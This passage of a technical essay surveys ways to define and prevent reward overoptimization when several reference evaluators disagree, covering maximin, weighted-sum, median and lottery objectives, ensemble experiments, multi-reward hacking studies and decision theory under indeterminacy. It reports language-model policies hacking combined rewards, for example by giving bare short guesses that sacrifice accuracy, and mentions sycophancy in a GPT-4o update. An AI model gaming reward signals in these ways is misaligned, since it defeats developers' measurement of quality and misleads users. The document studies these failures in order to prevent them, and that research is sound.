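The count doesn't show which references declined or by how much, so the report should also name each reference and give its estimated change with a margin of error. Readers can then see whether two declines came from near-copies of one model, and whether a decline concerns drug safety or style.

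## Training objectives that fit each definition

A developer who knows which declines count as failure can train the policy to avoid them, instead of only checking for them afterwards. Each definition suggests its own objectives. The table shows the choices that several of these objectives would lead to in the running example, with changes measured from c0.

| Quantity to maximize | c0 | c1 | c2 | c3 | Choice |
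|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | c0 |
| Lowest change | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 | c0 |
| Mean score | 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2 | c0 |
| Median score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | c0 or c1 |
| Median change | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | c1 |
| Maximal lottery (probabilities) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | a random draw |

All these objectives use the references' scores in training, which makes the references part of the proxy. Below, "reference" means an evaluator that was a reference before training began.

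### Holding every reference at its baseline

The any-reference definition translates directly into a constrained objective:

maximize J_P(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ J_i(π0) − t for every reference i in A.

With t = 0, only c0 satisfies the constraint in the running example, so training makes no progress. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues gave up possible improvement for the same reason.

Allowing small falls can lead the objective to select a worse checkpoint. If t is one point, c1 and c2 still violate the constraint, because each involves a fall of at least two points. At c3 every reference falls by exactly one point, so c3 now qualifies. It also has the highest proxy score, so the objective selects it, even though it is the only checkpoint that all three references score below the start. A developer who allows small falls can prevent this by also requiring that the mean of the references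 doesn't fall.

Another approach is to maximize the lowest score, which is called a *maximin* objective:

maximize over π the minimum over i of J_i(π).

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this to groups of people with different preferences. It fits one reward model to each group, then trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, with the usual KL penalty. It justifies this objective by the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member.

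Maximin compares policies by their lowest score, regardless of where each reference started, so it can favor a change that a baseline constraint would rule out. Suppose two references give the starting policy 8 and 3. A new policy with scores of 5 and 4 is better under maximin because the lowest score has risen from 3 to 4, but the first reference's score has fallen by three points, which is a failure under the any-reference definition. A move to 9 and 3 would satisfy the constraint but would not be an improvement under maximin.

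Maximizing the lowest *change* removes the conflict. The starting policy has a change of zero on every reference, so the best policy's lowest change is at least zero and no reference falls. This also prevents harsh evaluators from having undue influence. If R2 subtracted ten points from every score in the running example, it would always give the lowest score, and plain maximin would choose c1, the option R2 scores highest, but the changes from c0 would stay the same. The lowest change is a poor guide, however, when every option lowers at least one reference. If c0 were unavailable, maximizing it would mean choosing c3, where all the references fall a little, over c1, where one falls a lot and two rise.

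A developer also has to decide whether to take the minimum for each response or over the policy's average scores. Suppose two references score response A at 10 and 0, response B at 0 and 10, and response C at 4 and 4. Taking the minimum for each response favours C. Taking it over the averages favours giving A half the time and B the other half, which averages 5 from each reference even though one reference scores every response 0. *MaxMin-RLHF* uses averages, so it can favour such mixtures.

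### Rewards that add up to a logical "and"

The minimum responds only to the lowest score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a smoother way to stop strength on one property from cancelling weakness on another. For each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, they choose a response that is just good enough. A new response is "good" on that property if people would prefer it to the chosen one. The training reward for response y to prompt x is

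u(x, y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i*(x)),

where r_i is the reward model for property i, r_i*(x) is its score for the chosen response, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. If judgements on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

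The paper's example compares two responses on two properties. The first response has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses. The transformed reward is higher for the first, more balanced response because the product of its probabilities, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is about 1.8 times the second's, 0.45 × 0.99.

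They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured both qualities with a larger evaluator that was not used in training. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty. The raw sum usually did worse on one of the two properties, and its results deteriorated as the policy moved far from its starting point.

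This objective still doesn't satisfy the any-reference definition, because the transformation heavily penalizes a loss on one property but doesn't rule it out. If a response's chances on two properties go from 50% and 50% to 40% and 90%, it gets worse on the first property, but the product rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

### Weighted sums and a single floor

A nonnegative weighted sum of the references is enough for the all-references definition, because it cannot rise while all of them fall. In the running example, equal weights select c0, and putting nearly all the weight on R2 or R3 selects c1 or c2. No choice of weights selects c3, because c0 scores higher on every reference.

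A developer can instead keep some other proxy and require only that at least one reference stays at or above its baseline. This constraint permits c1 and c2 and rules out c3. The proxy is higher at c2 than at c1, so the objective selects c2, where R1 and R2 are both two points below their starting values.

The developer has to measure this floor from a fixed starting point, because a rule that only forbids individual steps that lower every score would allow the whole path from c0 to c3. A weighted sum doesn't have this weakness, because if it rises at every step, it also rises overall.

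Maximin maximizes a weighted average of the scores under the least favourable weights, which put everything on the lowest score. *MPO* (2025) uses this relationship to show that the *MaxMin-RLHF* objective generalizes training on a weighted sum. Like a weighted sum, maximin is safe against a unanimous decline, because if every reference falls, so does the lowest score. A developer chooses the weights of a sum in advance, while under maximin they shift during training to whichever reference has the lowest score.

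Maximizing a sum with fixed weights can lower the scores from references that are outnumbered. If nine references rise by one point each and a tenth falls by eight, the mean still rises by 0.1. Maximin has the opposite problem, because it allows large losses on nine references in exchange for a tiny gain on the lowest, provided none of the nine becomes the new lowest.

### Medians and votes

With an odd number of references, the median change is negative exactly when a majority of them have fallen, so maximizing the median change fits the majority definition. In the running example, this objective selects c1, where two references rise by a point and R1 falls by three. It would still select c1 if R1 had fallen by 300 points.

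The median *score*, by contrast, ties c0 with c1 at 3 points because it ignores which reference gave which score. The median change breaks the tie but depends on the baseline. If the developer selects c1 and makes it the new baseline, the median change favours c2. With c2 as the baseline, it favours c0, so training that keeps resetting its baseline could go round this majority cycle indefinitely.

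In ordinary RLHF, people with different standards label pairs of responses, and developers usually pool the labels and fit one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard fitting method combines the differing standards by Borda count, the voting rule based on average ranks. Ordinary RLHF therefore uses neither the median nor the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such training can pass over an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, which is a known defect of the Borda count.

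This can conflict with the majority definition. Suppose three of five references rank response A above B and B above C, while the other two rank B above C and C above A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two. But if first place earns two points and second place earns one, A gets 6 points and B gets 7. A reward model fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair would give B the higher reward. If A were the baseline, training on that reward would favour moving to B, which a majority of the references count as a decline.

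### A lottery that nothing beats

When majority preferences form a cycle, no single choice is safe from a challenge, so a *maximal lottery* chooses at random. Let M(x, y) be the number of references that prefer x to y, minus the number that prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q, where the sum runs over all pairs of options. In words, no alternative beats it on average.

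*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the maximal lottery as a target for training language models, and traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965. The lottery is the best strategy in a game between two players who each pick a response, with the vote margin as the payoff, so linear programming can find it efficiently. It gives a probability of one to a response that beats all the others, and spreads probability over the competing responses when the majority relation is cyclic. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the training target therefore reflects the unresolved disagreement, and the lottery is unique except when there are special ties.

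In the running example, c1 beats c0, c2 beats c1 and c0 beats c2, each by two votes to one. By symmetry, the lottery gives each a probability of one third. c3 loses to c0 by three votes and to c1 by one, and beats c2 by one. It therefore loses to the lottery by an average of one vote and gets no probability.

The lottery nevertheless fails the majority definition, because its average score is lower than c0's on two of the three references. It averages 2.33 on R1, 2.67 on R2 and 3 on R3, against 4, 3 and 2 for c0. A maximal lottery is chosen by counting how many references score one option above another, while the definition compares average scores on each reference, which also depend on the size of the gains and losses. A developer who trains towards a maximal lottery should therefore test the result with head-to-head comparisons against the baseline rather than average scores.

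A lottery doesn't protect minorities either. In the case with five references, A gets all the probability, and the two references that rank it last have no influence. Another practical drawback of random choice is that two users with the same question may get answers that follow different standards.

### Experiments with ensembles

The earliest large tests of these objectives on language models concerned error, not competing standards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard. They trained five small proxies on its labels, with different random seeds, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways to combine the proxies' scores for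 each response:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance between the five scores, which penalizes disagreement.

With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, eliminating it took a penalty twenty times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

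Coste and colleagues argue that worst-case optimization works as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overestimate the true reward. The lowest score is then never above the true reward, but the true reward can still fall, for example from 5 to 3 while the lowest score rises from 1 to 2. A decline is ruled out only if the lowest score ends up at least as high as the true reward was at the start.

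The variance penalty suits members that imperfectly copy one standard, because disagreement then suggests that some of them are wrong. It works much less well for references that have different standards. With λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues found best, c2 in the running example scores 2.33 − 0.78 = 1.56 and c3 scores 2 − 0.33 = 1.67. c3 ranks higher because the references disagree less about it, even though they all score it below the start.

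Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to produce 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing online posts, writing summaries faithful to a source, and helping a user in conversation. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

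Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble could correct an error that all its members shared. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the minimum of the members' scores worked worse than using the mean, the median or a mean penalized for disagreement, whereas Coste and colleagues found the minimum among the best methods. The two studies differed in several ways, including that one used real human preferences and the other used labels from a gold model, so neither result establishes a general ranking.

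Using different kinds of model as evaluators doesn't prevent overoptimization either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising.

### When the combined signals measure different things

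Two recent papers study rewards that combine training signals, such as correctness, brevity and format, that conflict by design. The results show what an optimizer does with a combined score, which matters for any developer who trains on one. But they don't show which definition of overoptimization is right, because a signal like brevity is not by itself a credible judgement of overall quality.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for correct maths answers and for a second property. In one setting, the second property was that the answer was shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which a correct answer can be. In another, it was that the final answer was negative, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that a model with 4 billion parameters answered correctly in at least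 one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Correct and brief | Correct and negative |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Constrained method | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Second reward only if correct | 58.1 | 63.2 |

In the brief setting, the sum, the minimum and the constrained method all produced bare guesses about nine tokens long. Correctness still ended well above its starting level, so a definition based on decline from the start would not count this as overoptimization. A constraint that held correctness at its baseline would also have allowed these guesses, because a weak starting policy sets a low baseline.

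The negative setting shows the limits of the all-references definition. Under the equal-weight sum, the share of negative answers rose from 0.5% to 100% while correctness fell below its starting level. The weighted-sum guarantee held, since the two signals did not both fall, but it did not protect correctness. Unequal weights were unreliable, as weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved correctness in the larger model but destroyed it in one with 1.7 billion parameters.

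The failure of the minimum is more surprising, because it rewards only responses that are both correct and brief. By the end of training, 20.5% of the responses from the policy trained on it were both, compared with 33.2% for the policy in the table's last row. Training on the minimum therefore failed to find an attainable policy that scores higher on the minimum itself. Some of these failures come from how the optimizer learns rather than from the objective itself.

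Li and colleagues explain the pull towards the easier reward with a small model. One behaviour always earns the second reward. Another aims at correctness and succeeds with probability ρ. Either behaviour earns both rewards together with probability η, in which case the distinction doesn't matter. If the combining rule f treats the two rewards alike, the easier behaviour is ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)].

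With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, an equal-weight average gives the easy behaviour a score of 0.55 and the hard one 0.505. They prove that an idealized version of GRPO, a common training method that compares responses to the same prompt, then converges on the easy behaviour from any starting policy.

Their remedy, in the last row of the table, gives credit for the second reward only when the answer is correct. Using it requires a reason to rank one signal above the others. Li and colleagues choose the signal that changes the policy least when used for training on its own, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't cover several equally important objectives, which is the situation with admissible references. A developer could still apply the idea where the references agree, by giving no credit to answers with an undisputed error and combining the references only for the remaining answers.

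Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same process while it happened. They gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length on maths problems. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. On three test sets, the averages for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

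| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on lower-scoring signals | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

If we treat the three signals as references, equal weights fail only under the any-reference definition, because two of the three signals rose. The method in the third row is closest to maximin, and it also left accuracy well below its starting level. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive method gives more weight to a signal that is low, unstable or no longer improving, and it was the only one of the four methods that beat the starting policy on all three measures.

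The training algorithm mattered as much as the weights. With PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, the same equal weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 18, so a developer can't judge an objective from its formula alone.

### Scores without a common scale

The mean, the minimum and the median of raw scores require the references to use comparable units. Multiplying R3's scores by five, as in the earlier example, makes the mean select c2 instead of c0. The rescaling doesn't affect the constraint with t = 0 or the maximal lottery, because they use only the direction of each score difference.

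Eisenstein and colleagues describe a further problem with reward models trained on pairwise choices. The training data determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model's scores for that prompt can all be shifted by any constant. These constants don't affect which response has the highest mean, but they make the minimum and the median meaningless. They dealt with this by pushing the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero. Subtracting the score of a baseline response to the same prompt would also remove the constant.

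The highest achievable reward can also vary with the prompt, as Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* when they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts. They argue that using one target for all prompts pushes some images past what is achievable, so the score can rise further only by exploiting the reward model. Their method compares each image with the best ones found for the same prompt.

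They also propose two measures that match the definitions here when those are applied to individual images. The *joint collapse rate* is the share of images that get worse by every reward, and the *joint domination rate* is the share that improve by every reward. Their method improved 48% of images by both rewards in a set of two, but only 17% by all the rewards in a set of four. The any-reference definition's requirement for success therefore becomes much harder to meet as references are added.

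### A reference that training has used

In another experiment, Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on a single reward, CLIP, and tracked three others as references. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and a second measure of how well images match their prompts had risen by 6.2%. Two models of human preference had fallen, by 2.8% and 4.4%, so a majority of the references declined. If Ba and colleagues had trained on the mean of all four rewards, the three references would have been targets too, and a rise in their scores would have been much weaker evidence of improvement.

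Training on a reference's score rewards the policy for raising the reference's error as much as for raising quality. The weighted-sum result still holds for references used in training, but it is no longer informative, because a policy that has raised a weighted sum of the references passes the all-references test by construction.

A developer therefore needs fresh references to check the result, and which references count as fresh depends on why the original ones disagree. If they are imperfect measures of one standard, any competent evaluator with that standard and independent errors will do. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their policies with a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training. In case it shared their errors, the researchers added a second evaluator, a prompted language model that had not been trained on those data.

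If the references apply different standards, a developer can't train on some and test on the rest. R3 rates c2 as the best checkpoint, while R1 and R2 both score it two points below the start, so R3 can't replace either of them. Each standard needs at least two evaluators, one for training and one held back for testing, so three standards need at least six. Where a standard belongs to a group of people, the held-back evaluator can be a new sample of their judgements, which is likely to be more independent than a second model trained on the same labels.

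Using a reference to choose among checkpoints makes it less reliable, though more slowly than training on it does. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that, apart from any constant leniency, the expected amount by which a panel overrates the best-scoring of K candidates is at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. Applied to checkpoints with v set to 1, the bound is 2.1 points for ten checkpoints and 3.7 for a thousand. A developer can therefore pick a checkpoint with a held-back reference and still keep that reference useful, provided a different one is used for the final evaluation. The bound requires the errors to stay equally well behaved on whatever responses the search produces. The paper warns that this can fail when the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, so the bound gives no assurance about a reference used in training.

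## Acting when the references are split

At checkpoint c2 of the running example, the R1 and R2 scores are each two points below where they started, and the R3 score is two points above. If the three references apply different standards, a supervaluationist would say there is no fact about whether c2 has declined, and grading more prompts would not change that. The developer still has to decide whether to continue training, stop, or release the model.

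Neither choice is neutral, because releasing c2 makes the model worse by two standards and keeping c0 withholds a model that is better by the third. c0 is the baseline, so it can't be called overoptimized. That is enough reason to keep c0 if the developer's duty is to avoid making the model worse, but not if it is to offer the best model available.

### Deciding without a fact

Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral rules. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) describes a voter who said something to Mary at a party that may have been a promise to vote for her, and who has since learned that Fred has better policies. The voter remembers everything, but the words were ambiguous, and the voter was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. Williams sorts the possible advice for such cases into three categories and picks the most promising view in each,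 but does not choose among the three.

Views in one category treat the case as ordinary uncertainty. The best known is based on Timothy Williamson's epistemicism, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, because they shift with tiny changes in how people use the words. Williams doubts that this works for moral words. If another community used "permissible" differently, we would think we disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that their word meant something else. He prefers a view developed by Elizabeth Barnes and others that indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world, but ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to it.

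This approach would give each reference a probability of being the right standard and average the changes, weighted by these probabilities. For c2, with a probability of one third each, the expected change is (−2 − 2 + 2)/3, or −0.67, so the developer keeps c0. This is the combined reference again, and it needs the same common scale and weights. Williams also thinks that only uncertainty about facts belongs in such an average. If the references differ over values, whether the developer ought to release c2 depends on whether R3's standard is correct, and the developer has no way to find that out.

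Ruth Chang's work on hard choices suggests another objection. Suppose R3 has a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, so that c0 and c2 tie. Correcting one spelling mistake in c2's responses would raise all three scores slightly and break the tie. But the references would be as divided about c2 as before, and few people would think the correction had settled the choice between c0 and c2.

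Views in the next category revise logic, so that borderline claims are neither true nor false, both true and false, or true to a degree. Williams tests these views on someone who has promised a bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. In their most workable forms, the "neither" and "both" views allow any choice in a borderline case, so they cannot explain why the spoon is the better choice. A developer who passes every checkpoint except those that fail on all three references makes a similar mistake, because c2 gets the same pass as a checkpoint that improved on all three.

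Williams therefore considers degrees of truth the best of the nonclassical views. The agent picks the option with the highest degree of permissibility, which is the share of precisifications on which the option is permissible. Suppose an option is permissible on a reference when no available option scores higher. If only c0 and c2 are available, c0 has degree 2/3 and c2 has degree 1/3, so the developer keeps c0. If c1 is also available, c0 scores highest on R1, c1 on R2 and c2 on R3, so all three have degree 1/3. The rule also undervalues compromise. A new checkpoint that scored 3.9 on every reference would have degree zero, because on each reference some other checkpoint scores 4. Williams acknowledges that a similar rule is known to fail for ordinary uncertainty.

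Williams's own proposal, *mind making*, keeps classical logic. An option is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible, but choosing it commits the agent to treating similar cases the same way in future. He defends this permission by pointing out that nobody can condemn the vote for Mary without taking a side on whether there was a promise. He adds that a good agent will still choose the spoon over the fork, because an arbitrary judgement is an unreliable way of doing the right thing.

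Under mind making, the developer may rely on R3 to justify releasing c2, but must then keep using a standard by which c2 was an improvement. At c3, R3 drops from 4 to 1 while R1 and R2 each rise by a point. The developer therefore can't switch to R1 and R2 to justify moving to c3.

### Single steps and whole plans

The commitment in mind making prevents a series of individually acceptable choices from ending badly. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga used a puzzle of this kind to argue that a perfectly rational person needs a single probability for each event. Suppose bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't, and bet B does the reverse. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But if someone's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, bet A has a negative expected value at 80% and bet B has one at 10%. A rule that judges each bet separately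 may then let the person reject both.

*A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (Rinard, 2015) answers the puzzle by applying supervaluationism to choices. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on some but not others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Rejecting bet A makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 60%, and rejecting bet B only if it is at most 40%. No function in the set permits rejecting both, so doing so is determinately impermissible.

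Applied to references instead of probability functions, Rinard's rule neither permits nor rules out either option when the choice is between c0 and c2. It rules out c3 when c0 is available. It also rules out a plan to move from c0 to c3, even though each step raises two scores. Applying the rule to whole plans therefore has the same effect as using a fixed baseline.

Rinard rejects the assumption that a decision theory must classify every action as either permissible or impermissible. Williams objects that, for someone who needs advice, Rinard's answer only restates the problem. Her verdict accurately describes c2, but the developer needs something else to choose between c2 and c0.

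In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz fills a similar gap by arguing that people who act on imprecise probabilities must accept a precise claim in order to act, which is close to mind making. This kind of answer has a drawback. Karge (2021) reports Seamus Bradley's objection that some solutions to Elga's puzzle undermine a central reason for using imprecise probabilities. Similarly, a developer who commits permanently to R3 behaves as if R3 had been the only reference from the start. Committing for one training run would leave the other references open for later runs, but a developer who changed references between runs could still get from c0 to c3, though more slowly.

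### Using what the references agree on

Amartya Sen's approach doesn't require the developer to adopt a single standard. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which no alternative is better than. In his example, a man can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, in which no one would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. Even after careful reasoning, he may be unable to rank the two, but he can still rank both above options that everyone agrees are worse. He may then choose either, and neither has to be the best.

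In the running example, all three references agree on only one comparison, that c0 is better than c3. That eliminates c3 and leaves c0, c1 and c2 as maximal options. If the developer had deleted c0, nothing would be better than c3 on every reference, and c3 would be maximal too. Keeping a usable copy of the starting policy therefore affects which later checkpoints are acceptable.

Sen's rule is more favorable to compromises than Rinard's. The checkpoint that scores 3.9 on every reference is maximal under Sen's rule, because no other option beats it on all three. Under Rinard's rule it is determinately impermissible, because each reference scores some other option higher. This difference disappears if the set also includes weighted averages of the references, since the compromise has by far the highest equal-weight mean. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision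 rules?* states Sen's rule for probabilities, allowing any option unless another has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

Sen also separates *tentative* gaps in a ranking, which more information or thought could fill, from *assertive* gaps, which remain after the reasoning is complete. When evaluator error causes the split at c2, the gap is tentative, and it makes sense to check the disputed responses before release. If the evaluators have different standards, checking will not close the gap. In either case, a deadline may force a choice. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, although either was much better than starving.

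People can often agree on more than the bare rankings. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) observes that we don't need an exact scale of happiness to know that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. Similarly, rough agreement about how to weight the references can be enough to identify the best option. If the scores share a scale and everyone gives R1 more than a quarter of the weight and R3 less than half, c0 has the highest weighted mean whatever the exact weights. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) develops partial rankings for subjects such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

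### Which mistake costs more

The maximal set still contains c2, and the analysis so far has not depended on how the developer will use the verdict. A wrong "failed" and a wrong "not failed" have different consequences in different uses, which suggests that no single definition suits every use.

A simple calculation, which is not a published result, connects these costs to the definitions. Let F be the cost of a wrong "failed" and N the cost of a wrong "not failed". Suppose n of k references have declined, each measures its own standard accurately, and all have equal weight. Calling the model a failure is then wrong by k − n standards, and calling it a success is wrong by n. "Failed" is the cheaper verdict when

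n × N > (k − n) × F.

With three references, the any-reference definition gives the verdict with the lower expected loss if N is more than twice F, and the all-references definition does if N is less than half of F. Between those limits, the majority definition does. At c2, where n is 2, "failed" has the lower expected loss unless a wrong "failed" is at least twice as bad as a wrong "not failed".

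The result is very different if the references share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. With the error rates used earlier (80% detection, 10% false alarms, and one checkpoint in ten truly worse), the any-reference rule minimizes expected harm only if a missed decline is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. The all-references rule does so only if a missed decline is less than about 0.6 times as bad. Missed declines must be worse relative to false alarms to justify acting on a lone decline here than when the standards differ, because here a lone decline is probably a false alarm, whereas with different standards it can be a real decline by one of them.

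| Use of the verdict | Cost of a wrong "failed" | Cost of a wrong "not failed" | Definition usually favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding of hacking | Discredits a sound method | Leaves a failure for others to find | All-references |
| Alarm for human review | Takes a reviewer's time | Leaves a bad model unexamined | Any-reference |
| Release | Delays an improvement | Exposes users to a worse model | Depends on the harm |
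| Training signal | Prevents useful learning | Rewards the flaw again and again | All-references for the reward, any-reference for the final check |

A published finding should hold whichever standard the reader accepts, so it makes sense to require every reference to decline. A claim that training did no harm also needs every reference to agree, so at c2 a careful researcher would report the count instead of publishing either claim. But if the model gives medical advice and no one else is likely to test it, leaving a failure unreported may be worse than wrongly criticizing the developer.

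The argument for using the any-reference definition as an alarm is strong because the verdict only starts an investigation. If a review takes an afternoon and the missed decline would reach thousands of users, a ratio far above 23 is plausible. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving models without much attention, which would make each alarm less useful. Retesting the reference that raised the alarm reduces this problem, as described earlier.

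Release is the hardest case because releasing a worse model and delaying a better one can both be serious errors. A developer with a good model already in use loses little by waiting, while one whose current model has a dangerous fault may harm users by delaying a replacement. The decision also depends on how far the developer can undo the release. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but could not undo the conversations that users had already had. A developer could use the any-reference definition for references that measure safety and the majority definition for those that measure style. By the calculation above, a developer who wanted to release c2 would have to argue that delay does at least twice as much harm as releasing a model that has become worse.

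Training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the reward, so errors in the signal don't average out. This would be a reason to use the any-reference definition, the strictest one, if a useful reward could satisfy it. But over a broad set of policies, no useful proxy is safe against every reference when the references conflict, whereas a nonnegative weighted sum of them at least prevents them all from declining together. The all-references definition is therefore the practical condition for the reward, with the any-reference definition applied afterwards to evaluators kept out of training.

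The weights in that sum should all be positive, although the all-references definition permits zeros. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, explains a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that omit some of the features people value. If every feature uses up limited resources, optimization that converges on the highest attainable proxy score pushes all the omitted features to their lowest possible values. A reward that gives R2 no weight could therefore do this to whatever R2 alone measures. Neth stresses that the theorem describes the long run and gives no rate, and that overall value can still end above its starting point if the omitted features cannot fall very far. In one of his examples, the proxy ignores one of two equally valued features, and total value still rises from 4 to about 4.25.

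### Choosing the definition after the result

If the right definition depends on its use, a developer can look at the scores and then pick the use whose definition gives the most convenient verdict. For example, a company could call c2 "not overoptimized" at release by applying the all-references definition, which it had adopted for research papers. Because the company could defend each definition for some purpose, an outsider would find it hard to show that the choice was dishonest.

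In the running example, there are 21 ways to reach a verdict on each checkpoint. The three references give seven possible sets, from one reference alone to all three, and each set can be used with any of the three definitions.

| Checkpoint | Ways to get "failed" | Ways to get "not failed" |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 6 | 15 |
| c2 | 13 | 8 |
| c3 | 21 | 0 |

A developer can get whichever verdict they want on c2, because eight of the available choices make it pass and thirteen make it fail. Only c3 gets the same verdict under every choice.

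The developer can prevent this by writing down the references, baseline, threshold and definition for each use before training begins, so that the different definitions are parts of one rule. The record should also state who decides what counts as a release, since otherwise the developer could reclassify a decision. For example, a limited trial with real users might count as research or as a release.

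A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be a bad one. For example, if OpenAI had committed in advance to its checks for the GPT-4o update, it would still have lacked a test for sycophancy. The developer needs a way to respond to problems nobody foresaw that doesn't also let it excuse problems the rule has already detected.

One solution is to allow changes to the set of references during a run only if they cannot help the model pass. The developer could then add references under the any-reference definition and remove them under the all-references definition. Under a majority definition, either kind of change may help the model, so all changes should wait until the next run. This rule protects only against lenient verdicts. A critic who wants the model to fail could still search for an unfavourable reference to add, so new references should still have to pass the admission checks.

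### When a reference may not belong

Fixing the admissible set in advance assumes that people can tell which references belong in it. This is unclear when an evaluator passes most of the competence checks but fails a few, or shares a little training data with the proxy. This uncertainty affects each definition differently.

| Checkpoint and doubtful reference | Any-reference | Majority | All-references |
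|---|---|---|---|
| c1, R1 in doubt | failure only if R1 belongs | no | no |
| c2, R1 in doubt | failure | failure only if R1 belongs | no |
| c2, R3 in doubt | failure | failure | failure only if R3 does not belong |

Under the any-reference definition, one doubtful reference changes the verdict only if it is the only one that has declined. Under the all-references definition, it does so only if every other reference has declined and it has not. Under the majority definition, a doubtful reference that has declined changes the verdict only when the others are evenly split, and one that has held steady does so only when the others that have declined outnumber those that have not by one.

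A developer could require a verdict to hold whether or not the doubtful references belong in the set. Under the any-reference definition, at least one undoubted reference must then decline before there is a failure. Under the all-references definition, a doubtful reference can block a finding of failure just as an undoubted one can. Suppose three undoubted references have all declined, and each of five doubtful ones independently has an 80% chance of showing a decline. All five will show a decline only about 33% of the time, so about two times in three the doubtful references will block a finding of failure that every undoubted reference supports.

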